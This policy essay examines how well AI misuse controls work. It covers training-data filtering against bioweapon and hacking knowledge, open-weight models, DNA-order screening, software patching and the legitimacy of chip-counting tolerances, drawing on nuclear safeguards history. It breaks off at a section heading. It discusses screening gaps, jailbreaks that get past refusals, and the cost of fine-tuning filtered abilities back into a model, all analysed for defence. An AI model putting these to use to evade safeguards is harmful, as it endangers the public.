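The best evidence that filtering training data can work as a safeguard comes from biology. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch after filtering out text on topics relevant to biological weapons. The filtered models knew much less about those topics and did no worse on unrelated tests. When fine-tuned on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, they resisted relearning it more than ten times better than models given earlier kinds of protection after training.

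That is a real advance over earlier methods. The Frontier Model Forum says a user can often reverse "unlearning", which tries to delete knowledge from a finished model, with modest effort and a small dataset. But the newer barrier still takes little chip time to overcome. By the formula for fine-tuning, training a model of that size on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, or nine hours on one H100. Collecting that much good text about weapons may be harder for an attacker than getting the chip.

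The filtered models could also still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. Filtering therefore protects less against someone who can find the right papers and wants help understanding them than against someone who has a model and little else. The experiment used small models, and the Frontier Model Forum raises the possibility that larger ones may work out some of the missing knowledge from harmless material.

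Hacking skill looks harder to remove. Moonshot AI removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 percent to 81 percent, still well above its predecessor's 33 percent.

The filter took away only 9.5 of the 57.5 points that the model would otherwise have gained over its predecessor. About five sixths of the gain remained, in a model that anyone has been able to download since November. The filter did double the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent, and that could matter in a real attack if the extra failures are the hardest tasks.

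Filtering did less for Moonshot AI than for O'Brien and colleagues, for at least two plausible reasons. First, knowledge of how to make a particular pathogen consists largely of specialised facts that a model needs for little else, whereas finding and exploiting a software flaw draws on the same skills as writing and repairing software, which no developer wants to remove. Second, O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data from the beginning. K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training, so a filter applied only at that later stage would leave in place whatever K3 had already learned.

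The tests also differ in that O'Brien and colleagues checked whether an attacker could put the knowledge back, whereas Moonshot AI's figures are for the model as released. Fine-tuning K3.1 Pro on 100 million tokens would cost about $350 by the earlier estimate. It is unknown whether that would recover the lost 9.5 points, but an attacker would have good reason to try.

AISI sees early evidence that filtering can block harmful abilities while preserving useful ones, but considers it unclear how precise and effective it will be in practice. Developers would also have to choose to use it. Filtering one company's model does nothing about another company's, so the level of risk depends on the most capable unfiltered open model.

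### How much of the misuse risk is left

The controls differ most in whom they stop, as the table sets out.

| Source of the misuse | Control that applies | Who still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| A novice using a commercial service | Refusals and classifiers | Those who choose a poorly guarded service |
| A skilled group using a commercial service | The same, plus monitoring of accounts | Those who find a jailbreak and escape notice |
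| Thieves after closed weights | Weight security | States, and insiders where a laboratory is still at SL2 |
| Anyone who downloads an open model | Filtered training data, if the developer used it | Most hackers; fewer people seeking biological help |
| A state running its own models | None that outsiders can rely on | The state |

Chip accounting adds little in the first four rows, because the commercial services run on declared chips and the thief or downloader needs very few. It is useful in the last row if the state's project takes thousands of undeclared chips, but accounting with a tolerance set by the frontier would catch a project of that size anyway. The gaps in these controls therefore do not justify a lower tolerance.

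Open-weight models limit what supporters of a frontier-based tolerance can promise. AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between defenders learning of a dangerous ability and attackers being able to make practical use of it. Strong safeguards on the best closed models create this buffer, and weight security keeps a thief from shortening it, but open-weight models end it. On the figures from 2026, the buffer for hacking lasts four to seven months from a closed model's release, or somewhat longer if the developer first withholds the model from the public.

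The buffer could be longer for biology, because filtering seems to work better there and a person with good instructions still has to carry out the laboratory work. But nobody has yet shown that filtering stays effective in an open model near the frontier, and the developers of the leading open models have no common obligation to try it.

A few months is long enough to patch a known flaw in widely used software, if the people who run it install the patch, but it is a short time to set up screening of DNA orders in every country that sells synthetic DNA. Once an open model has the relevant ability, any remaining protection must work against attackers whose model will not refuse their requests.

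## Whether defences in biology and computer security can carry the rest

A company that sells synthetic DNA can refuse to ship part of the smallpox genome, whether the customer got advice from a commercial chatbot, a stolen model or a textbook. Domain defences, such as this one, protect the field under attack, so they work no matter which model the attacker used or where it ran. The fourth premise relies on them to handle the misuse that gets past weight security and deployment safeguards.

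These defences also apply to small biological tools like AlphaFold, whose training a chip inventory would not catch. In *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools*, Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues (2023) examined such tools, which help scientists design proteins and other biological agents. One of them, RoseTTAFold, trained for four weeks on eight V100s, which together are about as fast as one H100. The same training would have cost about $10,000 in 2023. Moulange and colleagues concluded that controls on computing were impractical for such tools. They listed 25 other measures and counted screening DNA orders among the seven most promising.

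### How long defenders have

Toner counts the adaptation buffer from the point when people can clearly foresee a dangerous ability to the point when that ability is widely available:

buffer = warning before frontier models gain the ability + delay before it spreads

If tests gave six months' warning and open-weight models followed the frontier by another six months, defenders would have a year. Toner wants to lengthen the warning through better forecasting and the lag through limited delays in release.

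For computer security, she suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, building the best available models into defensive software before attackers can use equally good ones, and planning for recovery from a major attack. For biology, she suggests screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment, expanding disease monitoring, and developing vaccines and antivirals that work against many pathogens. She offers these as a sketch, since she is not an expert in either field.

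Toner also warns that the buffer may be too short. Several new threats could arrive within a few years, alongside economic and geopolitical turmoil, and in that case she is pessimistic about society's chances. Even a single threat could arrive before the defences are ready if infrastructure operators are very slow to change. She raises the possibility that a new technique suddenly makes models people have already downloaded much better at hacking. The ability would then spread almost immediately, and only an early warning would leave time to prepare.

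In biology, the need for laboratory work may delay misuse somewhat. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) describes a trial in which 153 novices did eight weeks of laboratory experiments, some with access to language models from mid-2025 and some without. The models did not substantially help with the full set of tasks needed to make a virus from scratch, but the novices who had them did better on 16 of the 17 individual tasks. The essay, whose authors helped fund the trial, bets that the next such result will be less reassuring.

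### Screening DNA orders

Anyone building a virus from its published sequence needs physical DNA, and most laboratories buy it. When scientists first made poliovirus this way in 2002, the work cost $300,000. IFP puts the price of the equivalent DNA today at under $1,000. About 200 companies in the world make gene-length DNA, so governments have far fewer businesses to supervise than if they tried to control pipettes or growth media. Screening an order takes four steps:

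1. The customer submits the sequence and says who they are.
2. Software compares the sequence with a database of "sequences of concern", which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins.
3. If something matches, the supplier checks whether the customer has a legitimate use for it, for example by looking at their employer and publications.
4. The supplier ships the order, refuses it or reports it to the authorities, and keeps a record.

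The software is cheap, and some of it is free. Checking customers has been the expensive part, but IFP cites a study in which AI assistance cut the cost from $14.04 to $1.18 per customer and was at least as accurate as a human reviewer. By comparison, a gene-length order typically costs $70 to $210.

AI can also help an attacker get past the comparison in step two. Two proteins can have similar shapes and effects even when their sequences differ. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) used open-source design software to produce such variants of toxins and other proteins of concern, and the screening tools missed thousands of them. The researchers then worked with the industry to update the tools. In a second trial, according to the engineering site GlobalSpec, the updated tools caught 97 percent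 of the most dangerous sequences.

The 3 percent may overstate the danger, because the sequences were computer predictions and many might not work as toxins. IFP notes that researchers made a few harmless proteins redesigned in the same way, and these did not reliably keep their function. But the design software dates from around 2023, and newer tools may do better. Screening companies will have to keep updating their products, as antivirus companies do.

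Other gaps in screening have little to do with redesigned proteins. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) report in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that new ways of assembling genomes from short fragments have made gene-length screening insufficient on its own. Short fragments are harder to judge because each contains less information. Up to five times as many companies make them as make gene-length DNA. A buyer can also split an order among several suppliers, none of which sees the whole. A shared clearing house could compare orders across companies, but work on one has only begun. Benchtop synthesisers print DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, so orders go unscreened unless the machine screens each job itself.

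### Why partial screening does little

It might seem that a single careless supplier would make everyone else's screening pointless. IFP disagrees, as long as attackers cannot tell which suppliers screen. A simplified version of its reasoning uses three numbers: the share of suppliers that screen (c), the chance that a screening supplier catches a dangerous order (e), and the chance that an attacker who is caught gives up or is arrested (r). An attacker who picks suppliers at random, and tries again after each failure unless stopped, eventually succeeds with probability:

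P = (1 − ce) / (1 − ce(1 − r))

The table assumes that e is 90 percent, IFP's target for suppliers, and that r is 50 percent, a figure chosen for illustration.

| Share of suppliers that screen | Chance that the attacker eventually gets the DNA |
|---|---|
| 10% | 95% |
| 20% | 90% |
| 50% | 71% |
| 80% | 44% |
| 100% | 18% |

Going from 10 to 20 percent coverage lowers the attacker's chance of success by about 5 percentage points, while above 80 percent each further 10 points lowers it by about 13. In IFP's fuller model, which also includes attackers deterred from ordering by fear of being caught, protection improves rapidly once coverage passes 50 to 60 percent. IFP's target for 2030 is 80 percent.

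The results depend heavily on how attackers behave, and there is almost no evidence about that because nobody is known to have built a bioweapon from synthetic DNA. Staff at Sentinel Bio, which funds screening projects, wrote the essay. If an attacker can identify a supplier that does not screen, the attacker will order there and the formula no longer applies. For this reason IFP opposes publishing lists of the companies that screen.

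### Where the law requires screening

American screening grew out of voluntary efforts by private companies after the poliovirus work. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes the history since then as a series of reactive steps by companies and the federal government. In June 2026, IFP wrote that governments had not yet implemented any screening mandate, and that tests had repeatedly shown a determined buyer could obtain hazardous sequences.

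On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national DNA screening policy with penalties. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, laboratories that take federal money for life-sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 nucleotides (the letters of DNA) or more, verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines may run only jobs that an approved screening program has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding and be barred from federal money for up to five years.

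The policy does not bind private companies or individuals who buy DNA with their own money. Many suppliers may choose to screen everyone, but one that serves only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Certification may also help an attacker a little, because federally funded laboratories need to know which suppliers are certified, and an attacker who finds out can order from one that isn't.

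| Place | Share of gene-length suppliers | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 33% | Leading companies have taken significant steps, according to IFP |
| United States | 25% | Required for federally funded buyers, with full force in October 2027; two bills in Congress could extend it to all suppliers |
| European Union | 11% | A screening requirement forms part of the proposed Biotech Act |
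| United Kingdom | Not given | Guidance only; decision on a legal requirement due by mid-2027 |
| New Zealand | Not given | Bill introduced |

The British entry comes from the UK government's July implementation report, *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026). In August, The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026) reported that ministers were considering amending existing law. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* compares voluntary guidance, conditions on research funding and a law requiring screening.

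If the United States and the European Union required every supplier on their territory to screen orders, they would cover 36 percent of the world's suppliers of gene-length DNA, which is below the level at which IFP expects rapid improvement. Adding China would bring the total to 69 percent. Voluntary screening elsewhere raises actual coverage, but a system without China would probably still fall short of the 80 percent target.

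Trade may spread screening without a treaty. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American conditions for market access could push foreign suppliers to screen. IFP knows of at least one case, in which a German supplier adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants.

The American policy also shows how slowly even a popular measure can move. A presidential order called for a new framework in May 2025, and the White House published the policy 15 months after its deadline. The policy will take full effect in October 2027, 29 months after the order. That delay is several times the four to seven months by which open models trailed closed ones at hacking in 2026. Biology may allow more time, but Toner thought the buffer for helping novices make known pathogens had already begun in 2025,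 so the whole delay falls within it.

### Routes that avoid the checkpoint

Screening does not stop someone from stealing a pathogen from a laboratory or modifying one from a living sample. In 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of reporting by the journal *Science*, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without synthesising it from scratch. Gronvall also worries about the benchtop machines already in use, because the policy encourages manufacturers to buy them back but does not require them to.

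Extracting a toxin from a plant doesn't require ordering DNA either, and the UK government is reviewing how easily people can get the ingredients. Monrad and colleagues are starting work on other checkpoints, such as companies that do laboratory work for hire, automated laboratories and collections of live pathogens. Each would need its own customer checks and rules.

Fraud and propaganda offer even less to control. A criminal who clones a voice to deceive someone's relatives does not need to order unusual materials. Banks can delay suspicious payments and families can agree on a password, but these defences depend on many people adopting them.

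### Containing an outbreak

If prevention fails, other defences can still limit the harm. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard report on American biosecurity, covers detection, attribution, response and resilience as well as prevention. Attribution, or working out who was responsible, may deter a government that fears retaliation.

Britain has some of the detection equipment in place. Eighteen hospital sites are setting up a service that reads all the genetic material in a patient's sample, so doctors do not have to guess which pathogen to test for. Diagnosis has so far taken an average of seven hours, compared with two to three days for standard tests. Britain also has a system for testing wastewater from 31 sites for 12 priority pathogens. This helps against known diseases, but a newly designed pathogen might not be among the 12, so the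 hospital method matters more for this threat.

Vaccines take much longer. Britain wants to be able to develop and scale up vaccines and treatments within 100 days. If cases of a new disease doubled every five days and nobody changed their behaviour, ten cases would become about ten million in that time:

10 × 2^(100/5) ≈ 10 million

Protective equipment, isolation and other measures that work against many diseases would therefore have to slow the spread until a vaccine arrived. Britain published a pandemic strategy in March 2026, backed by around £1 billion, part of which will replenish stocks of equipment.

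Poorer countries are much less able to defend themselves. IFP notes that the COVID-19 vaccination campaign was the fastest in history, yet low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate coverage. A defence that works in Britain gives little protection to a country without the hospitals, laboratories or money to copy it. Richer countries would suffer too, because a pandemic that spreads unchecked in one place can keep reaching others.

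### Why finding a software flaw is only the start

A flaw in a program endangers each computer running it until somebody installs a fix on that computer. Before then, someone has to find and report the flaw, and the maker has to write, test and release a fix. The release can increase the danger for a time, because attackers can compare the old and new versions to see what the maker changed. In March 2017 Microsoft released a fix for a flaw in Windows. Two months later, the WannaCry worm used that flaw to lock computers around the world that still lacked the fix, including many in British hospitals.

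AI can speed up finding and fixing software flaws. Suppose this takes 60 days for one flaw, and installing the fix everywhere takes another 90. If AI cut the first stage to two days, the total would fall from 150 days to 92. Nearly all the remaining time would go to installation, which depends on whether the machines' owners know about the fix, have staff to test it and can tolerate the downtime.

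The next table shows how much installation speed matters. It assumes that a fix is ready when a closed model can first exploit the flaw, and that comparable open models arrive four to seven months later. The installation speeds are invented.

| Time for half the remaining systems to install the fix | Unprotected after 4 months | Unprotected after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6% | 1% |
| 3 months | 40% | 20% |
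| 12 months | 79% | 67% |

Phones and web browsers that update themselves should do better than the top row. Power and water systems may resemble the bottom row because, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, their operators often leave software unpatched for years. For these systems, a longer head start in finding flaws helps little unless operators also isolate the machines from the internet, keep manual controls or install spare equipment that lets them stop one unit at a time.

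Early access to strong models, such as Anthropic's unguarded version of Fable 5, gives defenders an advantage. If the maker of a widely used program gets such a model first, it can look for flaws on behalf of every customer. An attacker who later gets a similar model will probably find many of the same flaws, but the maker may have fixed them by then. Toner accepts that strong models can defend against weaker ones to some extent, but only as one part of a wider effort.

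This advantage has limits. Attackers may look at programs that nobody checked, such as software a company wrote for its own use and no longer maintains. They may also combine several minor flaws that defenders judged harmless. AISI found that OpenAI's newest models broke into a well-defended simulated network in every completed run, which suggests that defenders have a great deal to fix. A company can run the same test on its own network, but then it needs people to act on the results.

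Access programmes are also likely to favour large organisations that the AI companies already know. Smaller ones can use open-weight models, which some evaluators found as good as leading American models at investigating attacks. A rural hospital or a ministry in a poor country may be able to afford such a model but have nobody to install the fixes it recommends. Software makers could help most by releasing fixes that install automatically and supporting old products for longer.

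### Defences in place and defences still to come

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make the general case for relying on these measures. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to stay widely available, so they want a broad portfolio of defences beyond aligning models and preventing their spread. They call resilience "the most neglected component today" and say it must become central. They are starting a research organisation that will, among other things, propose ways to improve resilience.

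Kapoor and colleagues also argue that the pace of society's transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on progress in AI. If they are right, some attackers will be slow to adopt AI, but defenders will probably be slower. A small criminal group can change its methods in a week, while a water company may need a new budget, a contractor and a regulator's approval. Their argument therefore supports starting work on defences early, but gives little reason to expect them to be ready on time.

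Few of the defences that a high tolerance would rely on are fully in place. Some DNA suppliers screen voluntarily, many software makers distribute fixes automatically, and Britain has begun to expand its disease monitoring. The United States has a written screening policy, but the agency that must write its standards, approve screening programs and test suppliers has no guaranteed funding for the work. A legal duty on every supplier to screen is still only proposed in the places listed earlier. Monrad and colleagues wrote in November that, as far as they could tell, nobody was working full-time on securing benchtop synthesisers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) calls the American system structurally incapable of detecting and responding to certain classes of threat.

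So the fourth premise is much weaker as a description of the present than as a plan. The plan is plausible in biology, where there are few suppliers and the cost is modest. Researchers cited by IFP estimate that mandatory screening in Britain would avoid £3.50 of harm for every £1 spent. The plan is less convincing in computer security, where millions of owners have to act, and it hardly covers fraud.

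These gaps affect what negotiators can honestly promise, though they do not make a low tolerance more useful. If an agreement took effect at the start of 2027 and left biological misuse to other controls, the American screening rules would not be in full force for another nine months, and a privately funded customer would still be free to buy from a supplier that does not screen.

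## Whether a high tolerance costs the regime its legitimacy

Inspectors who aimed only to detect losses of 20,000 chips could meet that aim while a small group used eight unregistered chips to plan an attack. Other controls would have had to fail too, but many people would still ask why governments had built a system for counting chips that never looked for the ones the attackers used. If enough of them stopped supporting the system, it might no longer be able to control frontier development either. This objection to a frontier-based tolerance is political, and it would still matter even if everyone agreed that no inspector could have found the eight chips.

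### Two senses of legitimacy

Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, distinguish two senses of legitimacy. An institution is legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it has the right to rule, which includes making rules and penalizing violations. It is legitimate in the normative sense if it actually has that right. An inspectorate might lose support it deserves after a newspaper scare, or keep undeserved support for years by hiding its failures.

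Buchanan and Keohane do not think that the consent of states is enough to make an institution legitimate, since many governments abuse their own citizens. Nor do they think it realistic to demand worldwide democracy. They look for the continuing consent of democratic states, openness to outside criticism, and three further qualities:

- **Minimal moral acceptability:** the institution does not persist in violating basic human rights.
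- **Comparative benefit:** it provides something states could not otherwise get, and no feasible alternative would do significantly better.
- **Integrity:** its performance does not fall egregiously short of the procedures and goals it professes.

In their view, an institution has a stronger claim to legitimacy the more of these qualities it has and the more fully it has them.

Their main example of failed integrity is the United Nations Oil-for-Food Program of the 1990s, which let Iraq sell oil under strict controls to pay for food. Iraq sold $64.2 billion worth of oil. More than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein and his associates, and UN officials did not follow their own accountability procedures.

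The integrity test compares an institution with its own promises, so whether a chip agreement passes depends heavily on its wording. If governments promise that chip accounting will keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, a regime with a tolerance of 20,000 chips fails the test from the first day. If they promise to detect hidden projects large enough to advance the frontier, a regime with the same tolerance could pass. Changing the wording helps much less with comparative benefit, because an institution can keep a modest promise that is worth little to some of its members.

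### The objection step by step

As a chain of premises, the objection runs as follows:

1. States and their citizens accept inspection in return for safety.
2. A high tolerance leaves enough chips unaccounted for to do serious harm.
3. People will see this as a failure, or as a licence to cheat.
4. Support, money and compliance will then erode, and control of the frontier will go with them.

This case draws on authors who were mostly writing about other subjects. Its first and last steps come from Buchanan and Keohane, who argue that the basic reason to treat an institution's rules as binding is that it provides benefits people cannot get without it, and that states may stop coordinating around an institution they widely regard as illegitimate. The middle step comes from nuclear specialists. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*,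 argues that the nuclear industry will not win public confidence while dozens of bombs' worth of material could go missing each year undetected. Among writers on AI, Daley (2026) comes closest to this case in *Proving the Negative*, but is writing about how much uncertainty governments will accept about large training runs, not about misuse on a few missing chips.

The premise about harm is arithmetically correct, since 20,000 missing chips would fill 2,500 eight-chip servers. But the tolerance isn't always the reason those chips stay hidden. Lowering it would not make sites with fewer than 10,000 chips, the detection limit in the example, any easier to find.

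The complaint is fairer between 10,000 and 20,000 chips, because inspectors could probably find a careless violator of that size but the agreement would not require them to try. Legitimacy is therefore a reason to set the tolerance no higher than the level inspectors can reliably detect at a reasonable cost, even if the frontier calculation would allow a higher one.

The legal limit would stay at 16 chips, so critics who say a high tolerance licenses cheating are confusing the tolerance with the limit. People may still make this mistake, and a government looking for an excuse may make it on purpose. Nuclear safeguards provide three decades of evidence on whether such mistakes would destroy support for the regime.

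### The dispute over the nuclear quantities

In August 1994 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, asked the IAEA to cut its significant quantities about eightfold, from 8 kilograms to 1 for plutonium and from 25 to 3 for highly enriched uranium. Cochran and Paine (1995) explained the NRDC's reasons in *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed*. The IAEA had defended its figures as suitable for a country's first bomb and said that only nuclear powers had the sophisticated techniques to manage with much less. Cochran and Paine countered that the Nagasaki bomb contained 6.1 kilograms of plutonium, and they calculated that half as much in the same design would still have produced a kiloton explosion, enough to wreck a city centre. By 1951 American designers had achieved that yield with 1 or 2 kilograms, and much of what they knew had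 since been published.

Cochran and Paine also argued that the significant quantity should be well below the minimum for one bomb, because a state could take a little material from each of several plants. The same argument applies to chips, since a state that wanted 20,000 could take 1,000 from each of twenty sites.

They used a simplified fuel plant to show what the change would mean for inspectors. The plant handles 700 kilograms of plutonium a year, and 15 kilograms of that sticks inside the equipment, where instruments can measure it only to within 10 percent. The uncertainty therefore grows by 1.5 kilograms a year, passing 1 kilogram within the first year and approaching 8 kilograms after about five. With a 1-kilogram threshold, inspectors would have to ask for a shutdown and a clean-out in the first year. With an 8-kilogram threshold, they could wait another four years, during which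 a state could hide the theft of several bombs' worth of plutonium within the measurement error.

The reactions, which Cochran and Paine reprint from newspapers of the time, were divided over cost as much as physics. David Kyd, the IAEA's spokesman, acknowledged that the agency had known for some time that its estimates were too high. "We are in the hands of our member states," he told the *Wall Street Journal*. He said the 121 members preferred the higher values, partly because lower ones could easily double the $68 million a year the agency spent on inspections. Marilyn Meigs, of the American subsidiary of British Nuclear Fuels, said companies would have to refit every factory, truck and train with new instruments, and accused the NRDC of trying to shut down the plutonium industry.

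Weapons experts disagreed. The physicist Richard Garwin wanted the plutonium figure lowered to at most 4 kilograms. Carson Mark, who had led bomb design at Los Alamos for twenty years, doubted that terrorists could build a weapon with less material than the IAEA assumed, and called announcing a lower standard a "self-deluding mistake".

The head of the IAEA's safeguards department replied formally in September. He wrote that the agency had reviewed its values repeatedly over 25 years, each time weighing the physics, the spread of weapons technology and the cost of inspection, and had found too little reason to change them. He added that detection is a continuum, since inspectors have some chance of noticing a loss of any size.

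The agency kept its values and still uses them. In 2005 Cochran repeated that they were not technically defensible. Moore wrote in December 2025 that the present values arguably leave a "hole" in the system. He wants governments to acknowledge the hole, keep it under review and change the values if the risk becomes too great.

This history counts against the premise that support will erode. Critics have said publicly for more than thirty years that the figure is far too high, and the agency's own spokesman agreed that it was too high, yet the regime survived. North Korea, the only state to announce that it was leaving the nuclear treaty, did so over other matters. The members' fear of higher costs also suggests that a stricter number would have strained the support that the objection is meant to protect.

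But the nuclear record is poor evidence about what voters would do after an attack, even though it is good evidence that a regime can survive criticism from experts. Nobody has exploded a bomb made from material that went missing in amounts below the significant quantity. Criminals and state hackers, however, already use AI, so the public could connect a chip inspectorate with real harm within months of its opening.

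The NRDC's complaint also contains a warning about stale numbers. The IAEA's stated fear was one bomb, and its figure no longer matched the amount a bomb required. A chip agreement could reach the same position much faster. Suppose it caps AI at a certain capability and sets the tolerance by the number of chips needed to exceed the cap. If the computing required falls threefold a year, the tolerance will be eight times too high in less than two years:

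3^1.9 ≈ 8

The IAEA's members have not changed its safeguards values since the 1970s, partly because stricter ones would cost them more. Members of a chip agreement would have the same incentive, so a fixed date for revising the tolerance may protect the agreement's credibility better than a low initial tolerance would.

### A strict goal that inspectors miss

While the NRDC said that the IAEA's goal was too lax, others had already found that the agency could not meet it. In 1990 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology examined plants that handle plutonium in bulk, and Lyman sets out his calculation for the large reprocessing plant at Rokkasho in Japan. The IAEA then expected measurement errors of about 1 percent at such plants. Miller applied the same 3.3 rule as in the earlier calculation for chips. His result implies that about 7,480 kilograms of plutonium would pass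 through the plant between yearly stocktakings:

3.29 × 0.01 × 7,480 kg ≈ 246 kg

That is more than 30 significant quantities. If the alarm is set to a 5 percent false-alarm rate, a loss of 8 kilograms would trigger it only about 6 percent of the time.

The agency knew that it was falling short. For a time it also used a relaxed standard based on what its instruments could detect, but by 1991 its published criteria no longer included that standard. Lyman notes that some people saw the removal as a move to stricter accounting, but that it could also have been a way to conceal how little the accounting could detect. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014) argue in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* that the agency had lowered its standard until its safeguards could meet it, instead of designing safeguards to meet the original standard. They found that many of the problems Miller described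 were still unsolved.

Some of the shortfalls became public embarrassments. By 1994 a fuel plant at Tokai in Japan could not account for about 69 kilograms of plutonium, which the operator thought was stuck in the equipment. The IAEA wanted the operator to cut open the sealed cabinets and recover it. The operator resisted until an American pressure group revealed the shortfall. The operator then spent $100 million on cleaning and new equipment, and announced in November 1996 that it had reduced the shortfall to less than 10 kilograms.

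In February 2005, after news of a 29.6-kilogram discrepancy at its Sellafield site, British Nuclear Fuels said that one of its plants there had the most advanced statistical controls in the world. Less than three months later, the public learned of a leak at the same plant. A pipe had leaked liquid containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium over about eight months before anyone noticed.

A very low tolerance for chips would risk the same problem. If an agreement promised to detect losses of 100 chips but its searches could find only sites with 10,000 or more, the gap would be a hundredfold, more than three times the one Miller found. Every hidden server room a journalist uncovered would be evidence that the inspectors had failed at their stated task. Such a story would also hurt a regime that aimed to detect losses of 20,000 chips, but its officials could truthfully say that they had never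 claimed to find sites that small.

Miller himself, however, thought that governments should treat the goals as performance criteria, both to keep international safeguards credible and to push national systems to be strict enough to deter theft by insiders. His view has some merit, since an ambitious goal can justify budgets and research that an easy one would not, and engineers sometimes eventually meet it.

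The experts who proposed the IAEA's inspection goals in 1977 wanted to set ambitious targets without promising to meet them. According to Cochran, they called the numbers provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not requirements. Critics held the agency to the numbers anyway, and it inspected less often than the goals implied because it was short of money and member states resisted. If the parties to a chip agreement want an ambitious target for detecting small losses, they would do better to publish it alongside the size of loss they commit to detecting, and to report how inspectors currently perform against each.

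Inspectors who try too hard to meet a strict goal can also make detection worse. Kuperman and colleagues report that false alarms interrupt production, and that operators who had too many have ignored the alarms or even switched off the detectors.

### Adequate and effective verification

American politicians argued over the same problem in Cold War debates about missile treaties with the Soviet Union. In the 1970s the official standard was "adequate" verification. *SALT II*, a paper on checking the 1979 treaty of that name, defines this as a chance of timely discovery high enough to deter a significant violation. The Reagan administration replaced "adequate" with "effective". The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* describes the new test as more stringent, with an emphasis on inspecting sites in person. But *The politics of verification* (1985), from the Stockholm International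 Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), calls the distinction little more than semantic, because under either word a government had to work out how much checking would reassure its officials and citizens.

Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator, gave the clearest definition of "effective" verification at Senate hearings on the INF treaty, which banned intermediate-range missiles. If the other side went beyond the treaty's limits "in any militarily significant way", he said, the United States should be able to detect the violation in time to respond and deny that side the benefit (quoted in Hafemeister 2005, *Presidential Report to the Congress*). In 1992, at hearings on the START treaty, Secretary of State James A. Baker III repeated Nitze's definition and added that verification should also reveal "patterns of marginal violations" that posed no immediate risk.

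Nitze's definition suits a frontier-based tolerance well. A loss of 3,000 chips would be acceptable under it if the chips could not produce a dangerous advance before other states had time to react. Secretary Baker's addition is harder to satisfy because it requires inspectors to pay attention to violations that are individually harmless. There is good reason to require this, since a series of small breaches may be a test of how inspectors react or the beginning of a large breach.

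Inspectors can notice a pattern without catching every violation in it. Suppose that the state in the earlier example keeps its 250,000 chips at 25 equal sites, that each site's account has a standard error of 10 chips, and that someone removes five chips from every site. At any single site, an alarm with a 5 percent false-alarm rate would go off only about 13 percent of the time. Across all the sites 125 chips are missing, and if the errors at different sites are unrelated, they partly cancel:

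combined standard error = 10 × √25 = 50 chips

The combined account would trigger an alarm about 80 percent of the time. If one mistake affects all the sites alike, such as a bad rule for counting broken chips, the errors add up to 250 and the chance of an alarm falls back to 13 percent. The method also works only for registered chips. Within those limits, a regime with a high tolerance could still meet much of the demand for patterns by comparing accounts it already holds.

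The demand is likely to come up, because small violations attract attention out of proportion to their effect. When the Senate approved START in 1992, it required the president to weigh the military significance of Soviet treaty violations against that of Soviet compliance. According to Hafemeister, then on the staff of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, the administration devoted 11 pages to violations, 2.3 to compliance and 1.3 to comparing the two. Hafemeister judges that none of the six clear violations of the INF treaty, which included parking missiles briefly outside a site's boundary, was militarily significant. Under the same treaty, the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles.

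Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, applies this history to a possible agreement under which the United States and China would declare large AI training runs and let each other monitor them. Technical evidence narrows the range of sensible standards, since instruments have detection limits, false alarms have measurable rates and evasion takes resources. But measurements can't determine how large an undeclared run inspectors must be able to catch, how quickly, or with what probability. Drawing on the historian Nancy Gallagher's work on nuclear verification, Daley regards the standard for adequate verification as a political settlement over how much of the remaining risk to accept, as it was when Washington and Moscow haggled over yearly inspections for a nuclear test ban.

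Daley particularly worries that the settlement will repeatedly break down. A government that fears spying restricts what inspectors may see. The restrictions leave doubt about its compliance, which opponents of the treaty in the other country use to demand a higher standard. Meeting that standard requires more access, which revives the fear of spying. Some of the opponents' technical objections will expose real defects, while others will be what Daley calls "killer amendments masquerading as engineering requirements".

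A low tolerance would make this cycle worse. Inspectors looking for hundred-chip sites would need access to far more buildings than inspectors looking for ten-thousand-chip sites, and would still leave more doubt about whether they had met their goal. With a high tolerance, opponents can say that the treaty lets thousands of chips vanish. Someone will attack any number negotiators choose, but they can publish how they derived it and agree on how to test it before any controversy arises. Daley recommends joint trials, in which experts from both countries measure what a monitoring system can detect and what secrets it leaks.

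### How four audiences would see the tolerance

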